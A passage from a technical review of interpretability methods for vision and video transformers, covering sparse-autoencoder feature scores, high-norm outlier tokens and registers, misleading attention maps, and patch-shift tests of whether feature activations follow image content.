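In a user study, people saw the top images for two features and picked the set that looked more focused. Their choice matched the score 79 percent of the time. Agreement was 93.5 percent when the two features' scores were far apart, but only 55.7 percent when they differed by less than 0.1, which is little better than guessing.

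Dokme and Vishwanath conclude that their similarity-based score can compare SAEs on one model but not SAEs on different models. When they measured similarity with each video model's own vectors, VideoMAE's features scored about 0.97 and DINOv2's about 0.36. When they used CLIP to measure similarity for both models, all the scores were between 0.67 and 0.68, so the earlier gap is not good evidence that VideoMAE is easier to interpret.

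Such a gap can arise because, under the formula, a feature that is equally active on every image still scores the average similarity of all pairs, which depends on the judge. Pach and colleagues found that CLIP's original neurons averaged 0.01 with DINOv2 as the judge and 0.48 with a smaller CLIP model. All six kinds of SAE on VideoMAE scored between 0.969 and 0.974, as one would expect if VideoMAE's vectors for almost any two clips pointed in nearly the same direction.

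The CLIP scores have the same weakness. Clips of hands moving things on tables look alike, so a meaningless feature could score close to 0.68. Shuffling a feature's activations among the clips and scoring it again would give the right baseline. The CLIP scores show that the gap between the models isn't reliable, but until someone reports that baseline, they don't show that the features of either model each represent a single thing. Differences between the SAEs on one model also call for caution, because most are under 0.1, and people barely agreed with the score on differences that small.

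### Steady features in the wrong place

A feature can be perfectly coherent across frames and still be incorrect. If a hand lifts a cup off a table in frame 8, a feature for the cup should switch off at the patch where the cup was. The contrastive loss discourages this because it pairs frame 7 with frame 8 and rewards similar activations. The reconstruction loss encourages it, since the vector has changed, but has less influence as λ grows. A feature that stayed on after the cup was gone would improve the coherence score.

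Camera movement makes this worse. Suppose the camera turns so that everything shifts one patch to the right in each frame. The cup moves from column 5 to column 6, but the loss still pairs column 5 in the first frame with column 5 in the next, which now shows bare table. The cup in column 6 counts as one of the other patches, so the loss pushes its activations away from those of the same cup one frame earlier.

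Dokme and Vishwanath acknowledge that assuming fixed positions works poorly when the camera moves. They suspect this explains their results on Kinetics-400, a dataset with more camera movement. Probe accuracy there was 33.3 percent with DINOv2's original vectors, 28.3 percent with the standard SAE and 30.5 percent with the contrastive loss. They suggest choosing the pairs with optical flow, which estimates where each part of the picture moves between frames. This would add errors from the flow estimate and would not help when an object disappears behind another.

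Making all features equally steady may also be a mistake. A feature for "kitchen" should last a whole scene, while one for "impact" should last a frame or two. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs for language models in which each feature has its own timescale, an idea that would suit video well.

### Telling motion from position

One of Dokme and Vishwanath's DINOv2 features was active mostly on the pushing hand in clips of people pushing things off tables. Because DINOv2 processes frames separately, this feature can only respond to what a push looks like in a still picture, such as a hand behind an object near an edge.

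In a video model it's harder to tell, because movement also changes what each frame shows. Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, designed a test for this. They made 3,000 videos of a white ball moving over a plain grey background. Instead of watching a fixed patch, they read each feature at whichever token contained the ball's centre, so the measurement moved with the object. They then calculated how the activation varied with the ball's motion within each video:

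C = (1/T) Σ_t (a_t − ā)(m_t − m̄)

Here a_t is the feature's activation at time t, m_t is a property of the motion such as speed, and ā and m̄ are their averages over the T time steps.

Li and colleagues choose the ball's starting position at random, independently of its motion, from an area larger than the screen, so the ball is equally likely to be at any visible position at every time step. If it always started on the left and sped up as it moved right, a feature for "ball on the right" would seem to respond to speed. With random starts, a feature that depends only on position has the same expected activation at every time step, so its average C is zero. An average clearly different from zero means that the feature depends on something besides the ball's current position.

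The SAEs were trained with a penalty on total activation because TopK features flicker. The test found 172 motion features out of 6,144 in VideoMAE, 62 out of 8,192 in V-JEPA 2, and none in DINOv2, which is the correct result for an image model. The counts are low partly because the videos were simple and most features were never active on them. The test can't identify which kind of motion a feature represents. In a model whose tokens each cover two frames, a token can also contain some motion information before attention adds information from other frames.

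To test whether the models rely on these motion features, Li and colleagues removed them from every token and measured accuracy on Something-Something v2. For a VideoMAE model trained on that dataset, accuracy fell from 62.9 to 57.2 percent, compared with 60.2 percent after removing the same number of random features. For V-JEPA 2, it fell from 68.1 to 57.8 percent, but removing random features lowered it further, to 56.2 percent. The classifier may recognise some actions by combining features that each describe a still frame.

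### Events and their boundaries

An event feature needs labels for when events start and end, and people often disagree about these times. *Can an LVLM Perceive Event Boundaries Like a Human?* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the Kinetics-GEBD dataset, in which several people marked the boundaries in each clip. A predicted boundary counts as correct if its distance from a marked one is at most 5 percent of the clip's length, which is half a second in a ten-second clip. The score uses whichever person's labels fit the predictions best.

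When Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked directly for the boundaries, most of those it gave were correct, but it missed many (precision 0.85, recall 0.55). A simple method without a language model looked for moments when the frames before were similar to one another, the frames after were similar to one another, and the two groups differed. It had a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.75. Refining its candidates with Gemini gave the best F1 score, 0.745.

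Researchers could score a feature's start and end times in the same way, using several people's labels and a stated tolerance. The frame-similarity method is a useful baseline, since a feature said to mark the start of events should outperform it. This test would also complement the coherence score, because an SAE that keeps its features on too long would miss the boundaries.

In video–language models, as in audio–language models, information from the input eventually moves to the text tokens. *Map the Flow* (2025) traces this route. According to the summary of its findings in *SPOD* (2026), frames exchange information in the early and middle layers, then the model connects the result with language and forms an answer in deeper layers. *CircuitProbe* (2025) manipulates chosen groups of video tokens to find where the model holds information about objects, using questions that require more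 than one frame to answer.

Some of these models also seem to encode time in a simple form. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports "temporal IDs" in LLaVA-Video, VideoLLaMA3 and Qwen2.5. These are directions in the models' vectors that indicate when something appears. The paper's tests on LLaVA-Video included adding these directions to the vectors to change the model's beliefs about timing. A feature that seems to detect an event could partly be encoding when the event appears. Researchers can check this by moving the event to a different point in the video.

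Asking a model when something happened cannot replace examining its internal features. *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026) tested video–language models on clips of regularly repeated events and had them list each event as well as give a final count. The lists sometimes left out events, added extra ones or did not match the final count. They help show where the model goes wrong, but they are part of its output, and an event missing from the list could still have activated a feature in an earlier layer.

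## Patch tokens that lose the content of their own patch

Comparing an activation map with an outline only makes sense if each token still describes its own patch, at least in part. In many vision transformers, a few tokens in each image seem to have lost much of the information they once encoded about their patch. These tokens tend to be on plain background, and their vectors are several times longer than those of other tokens. A feature that is active on one of them can produce a bright spot over empty sky in the activation map.

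### Probing

Most of what researchers know about these tokens comes from *probing*. A probe is a simple classifier that receives one token's vector and has to predict something about the image, while the vision model itself stays frozen. For a token vector h, a linear probe calculates

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where p contains one probability for each possible answer, and W and b are the only values that training changes. To test whether a token encodes its position, researchers use the places on the patch grid as the possible answers. To test for pixels, they drop the softmax and have the probe output the patch's colours. To test for information about the whole picture, they have it name the image's class from a single token.

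High probe accuracy shows that the information is present in a form a simple classifier can read. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that the information is absent, because it might be there in a form the probe can't use. Neither result shows whether the model uses the information. A probe can also gain accuracy by learning which answers are common, so its score needs a baseline.

### High-norm tokens in DINOv2

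Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of these tokens in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*. They mainly studied DINOv2-giant, which has 40 layers. At its output, most patch tokens had a norm (vector length) between 0 and 100, but 2.37 percent were above 150. These high-norm tokens began to stand out around layer 15, and only after a third of training. Of six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had them. The affected patches were very similar to their neighbours before the first attention layer, so the model could discard their content while losing little information.

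The probes gave these results:

| Probe | Normal tokens | High-norm tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Exact position | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Average distance from the true position | 0.79 | 5.09 |
| Error in reconstructing the patch's pixels | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Image class, ImageNet | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Image class, types of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% |

A single high-norm token, usually from the background, identified the aircraft nearly as well as the class token, which reached 87.3 percent. On ImageNet, high-norm tokens beat ordinary patch tokens by only about three points, so the evidence that they hold global information comes more from datasets with fine distinctions, such as aircraft and cars. The 22.8 percent accuracy in predicting position may overstate how much positional information the tokens retain, because high-norm tokens are more common near the edges of the image and a probe could learn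 where they usually occur.

Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models reuse the tokens of uninformative patches to store and process information about the whole image.

### What this does to an activation map

If a high-norm token on a patch of sky holds information about an aircraft elsewhere in the photo, an "aircraft" feature can be active on the sky patch.

The large norms of these tokens make the problem worse. *SINDER* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2024) reports average norms of 434.0 for high-norm tokens and 57.6 for the others in DINOv2-giant. Leaving aside an SAE's offsets, a feature's activation is proportional to the token's norm times the cosine of its angle with the feature's direction. A normal token with a cosine of 0.5 would get 57.6 × 0.5 = 28.8, while a high-norm token with a cosine of 0.1 would get 434.0 × 0.1 = 43.4, so the map would be brighter at the token that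 matches the feature less well.

High-norm tokens can also distort the SAE's training. With these average norms, 2.37 percent of the tokens would account for about 58 percent of the total squared length. Training an SAE to minimise squared error on the raw vectors would therefore prioritise reconstructing those tokens. Scaling all tokens to the same length before training avoids this.

High-norm tokens can also distort scores that compare a unit's activations with labelled outlines. Network Dissection marks only the top 0.5 percent of a unit's activations, so these tokens could fill the whole marked region even if the unit also responds to the object.

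A histogram of token norms is a quick check for these tokens. If it has two separate humps, researchers can leave the tokens in the higher-norm hump out of the map and report their activations separately. This doesn't catch everything. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that some tokens that clash with their surroundings have normal or even low norms.

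### Register tokens

Darcet and colleagues proposed giving the model somewhere else to put this information. They added a few *register tokens* to the sequence, each starting from a learned vector. Like the class token, registers have no source region and take part in attention at every layer. They are discarded after the final layer.

One register was enough to remove the visible spots from the attention maps, but Darcet and colleagues chose four, which add less than 2 percent to the computation. The registers also seemed to take over the role of the high-norm tokens. In a DINOv2 model without registers, a probe on a high-norm token classified 73.3 percent of aircraft correctly. A model with one register had no high-norm patch tokens, and a probe on the register reached 71.1 percent. The normal patch tokens encoded about as much local information as they did without registers.

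LOST finds objects without labels from the similarities between patches. On one standard set of photos, cleaner patch tokens raised the share of objects it located correctly from 35.3 to 55.4 percent with DINOv2. With OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, the share fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1 percent. For OpenCLIP, LOST used the attention values instead of the keys, and the maps made from values had no bright background spots even without registers. A token can therefore look abnormal in one kind of vector and normal in another from the same layer.

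Later models have kept registers. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that high-norm patches reappeared in a 7-billion-parameter model, mostly in the sky and other plain areas, and that four registers removed them. Another kind of outlier remained, in which a few entries of the vector were extremely large at every patch of every image. Removing these entries from the trained model barely changed its performance, and the model's final normalisation already shrinks them. Anyone who trains an SAE on these vectors should apply that normalisation, or rescale each entry if the vectors come from an earlier layer.

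Adding registers to a model that is already trained may not work. The robot policy in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) had unreadable attention maps. When its developers added registers and continued training, the outliers at first stayed where they were and the registers barely changed. After more training, which also involved other extra tokens and changes to the attention layers, the attention followed the bag of popcorn the robot was reaching for.

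Chen and colleagues used a different method to add registers to existing models. They averaged the patch tokens over many shifted and mirrored copies of an image, which removes much of the noise because the faulty tokens do not move with the picture. They then trained a copy of the model with registers to reproduce the averages. The method raised CLIP's average IoU on eight segmentation benchmarks from 32.2 to 41.9 percent.

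### Moving high-norm tokens without retraining

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, 2025) looked for the part of the model that creates high-norm tokens. In a base-size OpenCLIP model, the norms jumped after the small network in layer 6 that processes each token separately. Fewer than ten of that network's neurons had consistently high activations on these tokens, and the ones they mapped were active at every high-norm token in the image.

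To find these neurons automatically, Jiang and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over the high-norm positions in many images and took the ten with the highest averages. Then, while the model was running, they copied each of these neurons' highest activation to a token of their choice and set the neuron's activation at all other tokens to zero. The high norm moved to the chosen token, and so did the class token's attention. They could also arrange high-norm tokens in the shape of a heart. Changing random neurons had little effect.

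This is stronger evidence than a probe because it shows what determines the location. A bright spot at a high-norm token is therefore poor evidence about the patch underneath, since the same model can work with the high norm almost anywhere. But the high norm does have to be somewhere. When Jiang and colleagues set the neurons to zero without moving the activation, OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20 percent.

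They therefore moved the high norms to an extra token outside the image, which started as a vector of zeros. This cleaned the maps without training. In the large version of DINOv2, a probe on the added token classified 84.5 percent of ImageNet images correctly, the same as a probe on an original high-norm token. A probe on the class token classified 85.6 percent correctly, and a probe on a patch at the centre of the image 73.3 percent.

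In another experiment, moving high norms onto the tokens covering misleading words written on a picture made the model less likely to misclassify the picture. This supports the view that a token loses its local content when its norm becomes high.

The method needs adjusting for some models. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found two separate sources of outliers with the vision encoder SigLIP 2, and applied the method repeatedly to reduce them. Wang and colleagues instead repaired the weights of DINOv2-giant, fine-tuning it on 30,000 images to make the abnormal tokens resemble their neighbours. This took about six hours on one graphics processor. In a test of segmentation without labels on aerial photos, the repaired model had an IoU of 70.3 percent, compared with 67.0 for the original. The version with registers had 61.0, so registers don't improve patch tokens for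 every purpose.

### Which models have high-norm tokens

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the probes on DINOv2-giant and extended them to other models. They counted the 2 percent of tokens with the highest norms in each model as outliers:

| Model | Position, normal | Position, outlier | Image class, normal | Image class, outlier |
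|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-giant | 45.5% | 7.6% | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| DINOv2-small | 28.1% | 19.2% | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| OpenCLIP-base | 6.8% | 8.2% | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DeiT3-medium | 7.5% | 7.1% | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| Swin-small | 19.4% | 13.4% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8% | 100% | 69.3% | 63.5% |

The first row confirms the original result, with a larger gap on the position probe. DINOv2-small has no separate group of high-norm tokens, so its "outliers" are the ordinary tokens with the highest norms, and they classify images hardly better than the rest. OpenCLIP-base and DeiT3-medium do have high-norm tokens despite being fairly small, so model size alone doesn't explain them. For these two models, the position probe was too weak on all tokens to show a clear loss, but pixels were much harder to reconstruct from outliers.

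Swin and PVT, transformers that process an image at several resolutions, behave differently. In Swin, high-norm tokens form groups that match meaningful parts of the picture, and pixels are slightly easier to reconstruct from them. PVT's perfect score for position could arise merely because the outliers always occur at the same place on the grid.

The pattern varies outside transformers as well. *Norm or Direction?* (2026) classified images using only the tokens with the highest norms. In the vision model MambaOut, accuracy was best with the top 5 percent and fell with more tokens. In VMamba, accuracy rose with more tokens, which suggests that the model does not store information about the image's class mainly in its high-norm background tokens. Researchers therefore have to run the probes on the model they are studying.

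Baxevanakis and colleagues also distinguish high-norm tokens from high-attention tokens, which earlier work had treated as the same. In DINOv2-large, some background tokens receive a lot of attention from the class token without having an unusually high norm. Checking only norms would miss these tokens, and it could be a mistake to infer a high norm from high attention.

### Clean attention maps that mislead

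Researchers often explain a model's output by laying the class token's last-layer attention weights over the image and assuming that the output came from the brightest patches. Removing the background spots makes these maps look more convincing, but *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) shows that the maps can still be wrong.

Leaving aside its attention to itself, what the class token receives from attention in a model with registers is

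o = Σ_patches a_i v_i + Σ_registers a_j v_j

where a is an attention weight and v is a value vector. The map shows only the weights in the first sum. Because heat maps usually give the brightest patch full colour, a map can look the same whether the patches receive 90 percent of the attention or 5 percent.

Lappe and Giese tested how much each sum matters by setting the last layer's attention to the registers to zero, so that the class token could draw only on patches. They also did the reverse. Over many images, they measured whether images that are similar under each altered output are also similar under the unchanged one. For the small and base versions of DINOv2, the patch-only output nearly matched the full output. For the large and giant versions it did not, and in the giant version the register-only output came closer. A classifier trained on the full output also did poorly on the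 patch-only output of the two larger models.

In one photo, the giant model's attention map had no background spots, but the patch-only output had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the full output. The two vectors were nearly at right angles, so the map gave almost no information about the direction of the full output. Lappe and Giese note that the gap is not this large in every image.

The patches may still have been important, because the registers have no pixels of their own and got everything they held about the photo from patches in earlier layers. The last layer's map doesn't show which patches those were.

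Removing the registers doesn't solve the problem. In DINOv2-giant without registers, the class token's own vector from the previous layer outweighs what it receives from the patches, and the patch-only output is also a poor match. Attention maps are a better guide for the smaller versions, but they still cover only one layer.

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, found a similar problem with similarity maps. They scored each patch by the cosine similarity between its token and the class token, then checked whether the highest-scoring patch fell inside a box drawn around the object. For a transformer trained on ImageNet, it did so in 42.7 percent of images. Adding registers removed the high norms but only changed this figure to 41.5 percent. A convolutional network scored 68.4 percent. The expected score for a randomly chosen patch is the average share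 of the image that the boxes cover, so the transformer may not be much better than guessing.

Shi and colleagues then masked patches in the input image. Masking up to 70 percent of them, starting with those whose tokens were most similar to the class token, did not reduce accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. Masking the least similar 70 percent instead lowered accuracy by up to 60 percent. This suggests that the tokens most similar to the class token were mostly on patches whose pixels weren't needed for accurate predictions.

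They attribute this to attention spreading information about the object into the background. Restricting attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller transformer raised the box score from 50.1 to 59.8 percent, which supports the explanation. It also reduced classification accuracy from 72.3 to 63.9 percent.

### What high-norm tokens contain

Researchers disagree about what replaces the local content. Some think it is global information, mainly because of the classification probes. Wang and colleagues concluded instead that the tokens contain almost nothing specific to the image. In DINOv2-giant, high-norm tokens pointed in nearly the same direction, even across images. The average angle between them was 3.1 degrees within an image, compared with 72.8 degrees between patch tokens in general. Between different images, it was 5.5 degrees.

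Wang and colleagues could predict the direction of the high-norm tokens without an image. If you repeatedly multiply a vector by the same matrix, it turns towards the direction that the matrix stretches most, almost regardless of where it started. They approximated each layer by a matrix, multiplied the matrices together and calculated the direction that the product stretches most. From about layer 20, this was very close to the direction of the actual high-norm tokens.

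Tokens that share a direction can still differ between images. Two vectors of length 434 at an angle of 5.5 degrees are about 42 apart, which is nearly three-quarters of the length of a normal token. Lappe and Giese found the same pattern in registers. The longest register in the giant model had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, because a few enormous entries dominated the calculation. The model normalises each token before attention, which shrinks those entries and gives more influence to the others, which can vary between images. This largely settles the disagreement for the larger DINOv2 models. The direction is almost constant, but the tokens still hold information about the image, since a probe can use them to tell apart a thousand ImageNet classes.

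In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) propose a third view, that high-norm tokens store background texture. They trained separate SAEs on registers and high-norm patch tokens and had a vision–language model describe the nine patches where each feature was most active. The register features seemed to represent objects and other high-level concepts, and the high-norm features mostly texture and background. If they are right, a bright spot on the sky could describe the sky, and the map would be less misleading than it seems.

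They also removed the five most active features and measured the change in the model's final patch tokens. Similarity to the original tokens fell by 48.17 percent for register features but only 0.31 percent for high-norm features. On its own, this result would suggest that register features are far more important.

But removing the five *least* active register features reduced similarity by 47.05 percent, so the choice of features made a difference of only about one percentage point. A likely cause of the drop in both cases is that the edit replaces the register's vector with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. For the SAEs trained only on registers or only on high-norm tokens, the reconstruction had a cosine similarity of about 0.63 with the original vector, so replacing the vector without removing any features might cause a similar drop. Testing that replacement alone, or adding back the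 part that the SAE did not reconstruct, would show how much the features themselves matter.

A further experiment supports the same conclusion. Replacing one of the four registers with its average lowered similarity by about 0.01, while replacing two lowered it by about 0.50. Varma and colleagues conclude that the collapse depends mainly on how badly the edit disrupts the registers as a group, not on what the features mean.

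The choice of model is an even bigger problem. These experiments used layer 8 of DINOv2-small, a size at which neither Darcet and colleagues nor Baxevanakis and colleagues found high-norm outliers. Varma and colleagues took the 2.37 percent of patch tokens with the highest norms, a share that comes from the giant model. In the small model, these are probably ordinary tokens with somewhat longer vectors, and they may well still describe their own patches.

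Even in a larger model, the descriptions would be weak evidence. High-norm tokens usually lie on plain background, so someone who describes the patches under them will see plain background whatever the vectors contain. The texture proposal may be right for some models, but this study doesn't show that it holds for real high-norm tokens. A better test would be to repeat the study on DINOv2-giant, using whole images as well as patches for the labels.

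Registers seem to hold several kinds of global information. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 features on the base version of DINOv2 with registers. Some features were active only on registers and related to lighting, motion blur or style. *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (Drexlin, Hense and Dippel, 2026) trained a decoder to rebuild images from four registers alone. The rebuilt images kept some of the colour and texture but lost most of the objects and layout. When a decoder received an image's patch tokens together with registers from a recoloured copy, the colours of its output shifted towards those of the copy.

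These results fit the classification probes, since a vector can encode both an image's class and its lighting. They also don't show that the patch tokens lack this information. Adding registers to the patch tokens raised a probe's score for average colour from 0.573 to 0.663 (where 1 is perfect), but as Drexlin and colleagues point out, the score measures how easily the probe can read the colour, not how much information the patches contain.

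An activation map over the image cannot show where a feature is active if it is active only on registers, because registers have no position in the image. A high-norm patch token does have a position, but that position gives little information about what caused the activation. Testing whether the language model in a system such as LLaVA or InternVL relies on these tokens requires a separate experiment that removes them.

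## Shifting the input to see whether activations move with the content

Shifting the input tests, without labels, whether a feature describes what is in a patch. If it does, its activation should stay on the same piece of the scene when the frame moves. Suppose a "wheel" feature is active at row 8, column 5. Moving the frame one patch down and one to the right puts the same wheel at row 7, column 4, so the activation should appear there. If it appears in the sky instead, it depended on more than the pixels of the wheel patch.

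*Shift-equivariance* means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount and changes nothing else. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) limits the term to shifts by whole pixels. For a vision transformer, the practical unit is a whole patch, because a smaller shift changes which pixels are grouped together in each patch.

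### Two crops, one patch apart

Ro, Choi and Kim applied this test to SAE features in CLIP in *Beyond Semantics* (2026). For a model that divides its input into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, each 16 pixels wide and high, they resized each picture to 240 × 240 pixels and cut out two crops of 224 × 224. The first crop starts in the top left corner, and the second starts 16 pixels to the right and 16 pixels down. The patch at row r, column c of the second crop therefore has the same pixels as the patch at row r + 1, column c + 1 of the first.

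The crops share a 13 × 13 grid of patches, and each has 27 patches that the other lacks. A shared patch has the same pixels in both crops, but its position embedding and part of its surroundings differ. Ro and colleagues run the model and the SAE on both crops and keep each feature's activations at the shared patches, which gives two maps per feature. If a feature depended only on the content of each patch, its two maps would be identical.

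They compare the maps by *earth mover's distance*, after dividing each map by its total so that its values sum to 1. The distance is the least work needed to turn one map into the other, where work is the amount of activation moved multiplied by how far it moves, measured in patches. If 60 percent of a feature's activation stays on a car while the other 40 percent moves three patches, the distance is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. A simple correlation between the maps would depend little on how far the activation had moved.

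The *Contextual Dependency Score* (CDS) of a feature is the average distance as a fraction of the grid's diagonal:

CDS = (1 / kD) × Σ EMD(A_m, B_m), summed over the images m = 1 to k

D = (p − s)√2

Here A_m and B_m are the rescaled maps for image m, p is the number of patches along one side of a crop, and s is the shift in patches. Ro and colleagues use a shift of one patch and the k = 5 images that activate the feature most.

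For the 13 × 13 grid, D is about 18.4. A feature whose single peak moves 2 patches in every image scores 2/18.4 = 0.11, and one whose peak moves 5 patches scores 0.27. Ro and colleagues call a feature of this model (CLIP-B/16) unstable if it scores above 0.14, which is an average move of about 2.6 patches.

### Which tokens and features are unstable

Before scoring features, Ro and colleagues measured how much the class token's attention moved between the two crops. They separated attention to outlier tokens (those with very high norms) from attention to all other patch tokens, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. *Beyond Semantics* also reports the same test on three other kinds of vision transformer. These are the average distances in patches:

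| Model | Ordinary tokens | Outlier tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.50 | 5.39 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 1.33 | 4.41 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | 1.49 | 5.18 |
| DINOv2-base | 0.61 | 6.96 |
| DeiT3-base | 0.38 | 5.97 |
| SigLIP 2-base | 3.75 | 7.18 |

(CLIP-L/14 is a larger model with 14-pixel patches, and the 336px version takes larger images.)

If the outliers had stayed at fixed places in the frame, the distance would have been √2 (about 1.4) patches, because the frame moved one patch in each direction. They moved much further, so a small change at the edge of the picture seems enough to shift the high norms to different patches. The gap between the columns may be partly due to the small number of outliers, since a change in one moves a large share of the attention. However, in a CLIP-L/14 attention head that focuses on objects, ordinary tokens were even steadier, at 0.80.

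Larger shifts give better evidence that attention to ordinary tokens follows the scene. In CLIP-L/14-336px, increasing the shift from one patch to six raised the distance for ordinary tokens only from 1.49 to 1.96. Attention fixed to the frame would have moved about 8.5 patches relative to the scene. For outlier tokens, the distance stayed between 5.2 and 6.9.

Most SAE features had low scores, but the histograms also showed separate peaks at higher scores. Ro and colleagues placed each model's cutoff between the main peak and the higher ones:

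| Model | Cutoff | Same cutoff in patches | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.14 | 2.6 | 7,247 of 24,576 (29%) |
| CLIP-L/14 | 0.20 | 4.2 | 4,881 of 32,768 (15%) |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | 0.13 | 4.2 | 10,445 of 32,768 (32%) |

They interpret the score as a measure of *information scope*, the size of the area a feature draws on, with stable features having local scope and unstable ones having global scope. This matters for labelling because a feature called "dog" might combine evidence from the whole animal or respond only to a patch of fur.

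The unstable features are active mainly on outlier tokens. In CLIP-L/14, the unstable group's average activation was 2.7 at ordinary tokens and 171.6 at outliers, while the stable group averaged 52.4 and 25.4. The test therefore identifies many of the features associated with high-norm tokens without using the norms. This fits the evidence that such tokens hold information about the whole image, but it doesn't show what each unstable feature represents. In the examples Ro and colleagues present, the top images are related for some unstable features but have little in common for others.

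### Removing each group

To find out what information the two groups contain, Ro and colleagues subtracted each group's contribution from the patch vectors and trained new linear probes on what remained. The probes classified ImageNet photos, labelled the parts of ADE20K scenes and estimated depth in indoor photos:

| Model | Removed | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K mean IoU | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
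| CLIP-B/16 | Nothing | 74.82% | 25.87% | 0.884 |
| | Unstable | 75.54% | 26.02% | 0.862 |
| | Stable | 64.86% | 11.65% | 0.948 |
| CLIP-L/14 | Nothing | 80.82% | 26.66% | 0.803 |
| | Unstable | 81.28% | 26.44% | 0.799 |
| | Stable | 78.30% | 13.89% | 0.888 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | Nothing | 80.69% | 24.89% | 0.806 |
| | Unstable | 82.11% | 24.00% | 0.789 |
| | Stable | 82.89% | 15.48% | 0.883 |

Removing the stable features greatly reduced performance on segmentation, the task that depends most on local detail, while removing the unstable ones hardly changed it. The same happened in the other three kinds of model. In DeiT3, for example, removing the stable features cut the IoU from 26.48 to 8.38 percent.

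This supports the division into local and global features, but the comparison is uneven. In CLIP-B/16, the stable group has more than twice as many features and accounts for about 95 percent of the two groups' activation at ordinary tokens. Removing that much activation would harm segmentation almost regardless of how the researchers had chosen the features. Removing a random group with the same total activation would be a useful control.

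The depth test also provides little evidence about global information. Its probe received the unaltered class token along with every patch token, so it could still use information about the whole scene after Ro and colleagues removed the unstable features. Small differences in the table, such as 25.87 against 26.02, probably mean nothing, because each figure is the best of five training runs.

CLIP-L/14-336px is an exception on ImageNet. Removing the stable features improved its accuracy from 80.69 to 82.89 percent, and removing the unstable ones improved it too. Better accuracy after a removal therefore can't show that the removed features were useless, since they may just have made the remaining information harder for a linear probe to use.

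Ro and colleagues suggest that this model has learned stable features for background patches and that its outlier tokens share many of them. Consistent with this, the stable group was more active at outliers (89.3) than at ordinary tokens (50.9), the reverse of the pattern in the other two CLIP models. The ImageNet probe averages all the patch tokens, so removing background features might help it. In DINOv2, DeiT3 and SigLIP 2, removing stable features lowered ImageNet accuracy less in larger models, which suggests that their unstable features hold more information that a linear probe can use for classification.

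### What a low score can hide

A feature can get a low score without following the content. For example, a feature might be active at the centre of the frame whatever the picture shows. On the aligned 13 × 13 grid, its peak moves one patch down and one across, so it scores √2/18.4 = 0.08, well below the cutoff. It would score about 0.07 in CLIP-L/14 and 0.04 in the 336px version, and would count as local in all three.

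A larger shift fixes this. With a shift of four patches, a feature fixed to the centre scores 4√2/(10√2) = 0.40, while one that follows the content still scores close to zero. Ro and colleagues tried larger shifts only for attention, so it would be worth measuring the feature scores again with larger shifts.

A low score doesn't prove that a feature has local scope, either. If an "indoor scene" feature is equally active on every patch of both crops, the two maps are identical and the score is zero, even though the feature describes the whole picture. Rescaling the maps also hides changes in strength. If a peak drops from 10 to 1 without moving, the score is still zero, and a map with no activation can't be rescaled.

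Each feature's score is an average over only five images. On the 13 × 13 grid, a feature that does not move in four images and moves 13 patches in the fifth scores just over 0.14, so one unusual photo can cause a feature to be classed as unstable. The five images are also the ones that activate the feature most, and weaker activations may behave differently. Measuring more images and reporting the spread as well as the average would show whether a feature moves slightly in every image or far in only a few.

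When a feature does move, the test doesn't show whether the new position embedding or the changed surroundings caused the move. Researchers could separate the two by leaving a crop where it is and replacing only the patches along its edge, which changes the surroundings but keeps every position. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a different approach, in which training includes a learned matrix for how the model's activations change when the input is transformed. A feature can then change in a predictable way without counting as a different feature.

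The most important limit is that shifting the frame moves everything in the picture together. The "dog" feature that is brightest on a patch of lawn could stay on the same grass and get a low score, because the dog moves with the lawn. Moving only the dog across the lawn would show that the activation stays with the grass.

A low score therefore rules out large jumps caused by a small change of frame, such as those of outlier tokens. It is reasonable evidence that an activation is tied to a place in the scene, especially if the score stays low under larger shifts. It doesn't show that the place contains the cause, or that the feature's label is right. A feature labeled "wheel" could have a low score and still be responding to hubcaps, or to round dark things in general.

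### Shifting a recording by whole frames

To run the same test on sound, researchers could delay a recording by a whole number of frames, move the resulting activation curves back by the same number, and compare them with the original curves. No published study seems to have done this for single features. *AudioSAE* measures how stable features are across training runs, layers and models, but not across shifts in time. Researchers could use its measure of overlap to compare the frames where a feature is active before and after the delay.

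A test that shifts the input has to match up the output frames that cover the same content. Meghanani and Hain (2026), in *Position-invariant Fine-tuning of Speech Enhancement Models with Self-supervised Speech Representations*, do this for HuBERT. They add silence to both ends of a clean recording, in multiples of 320 samples (20 milliseconds), run HuBERT, and drop the extra frames from its output. The remaining frames cover the same speech as before the padding but come later in the sequence.

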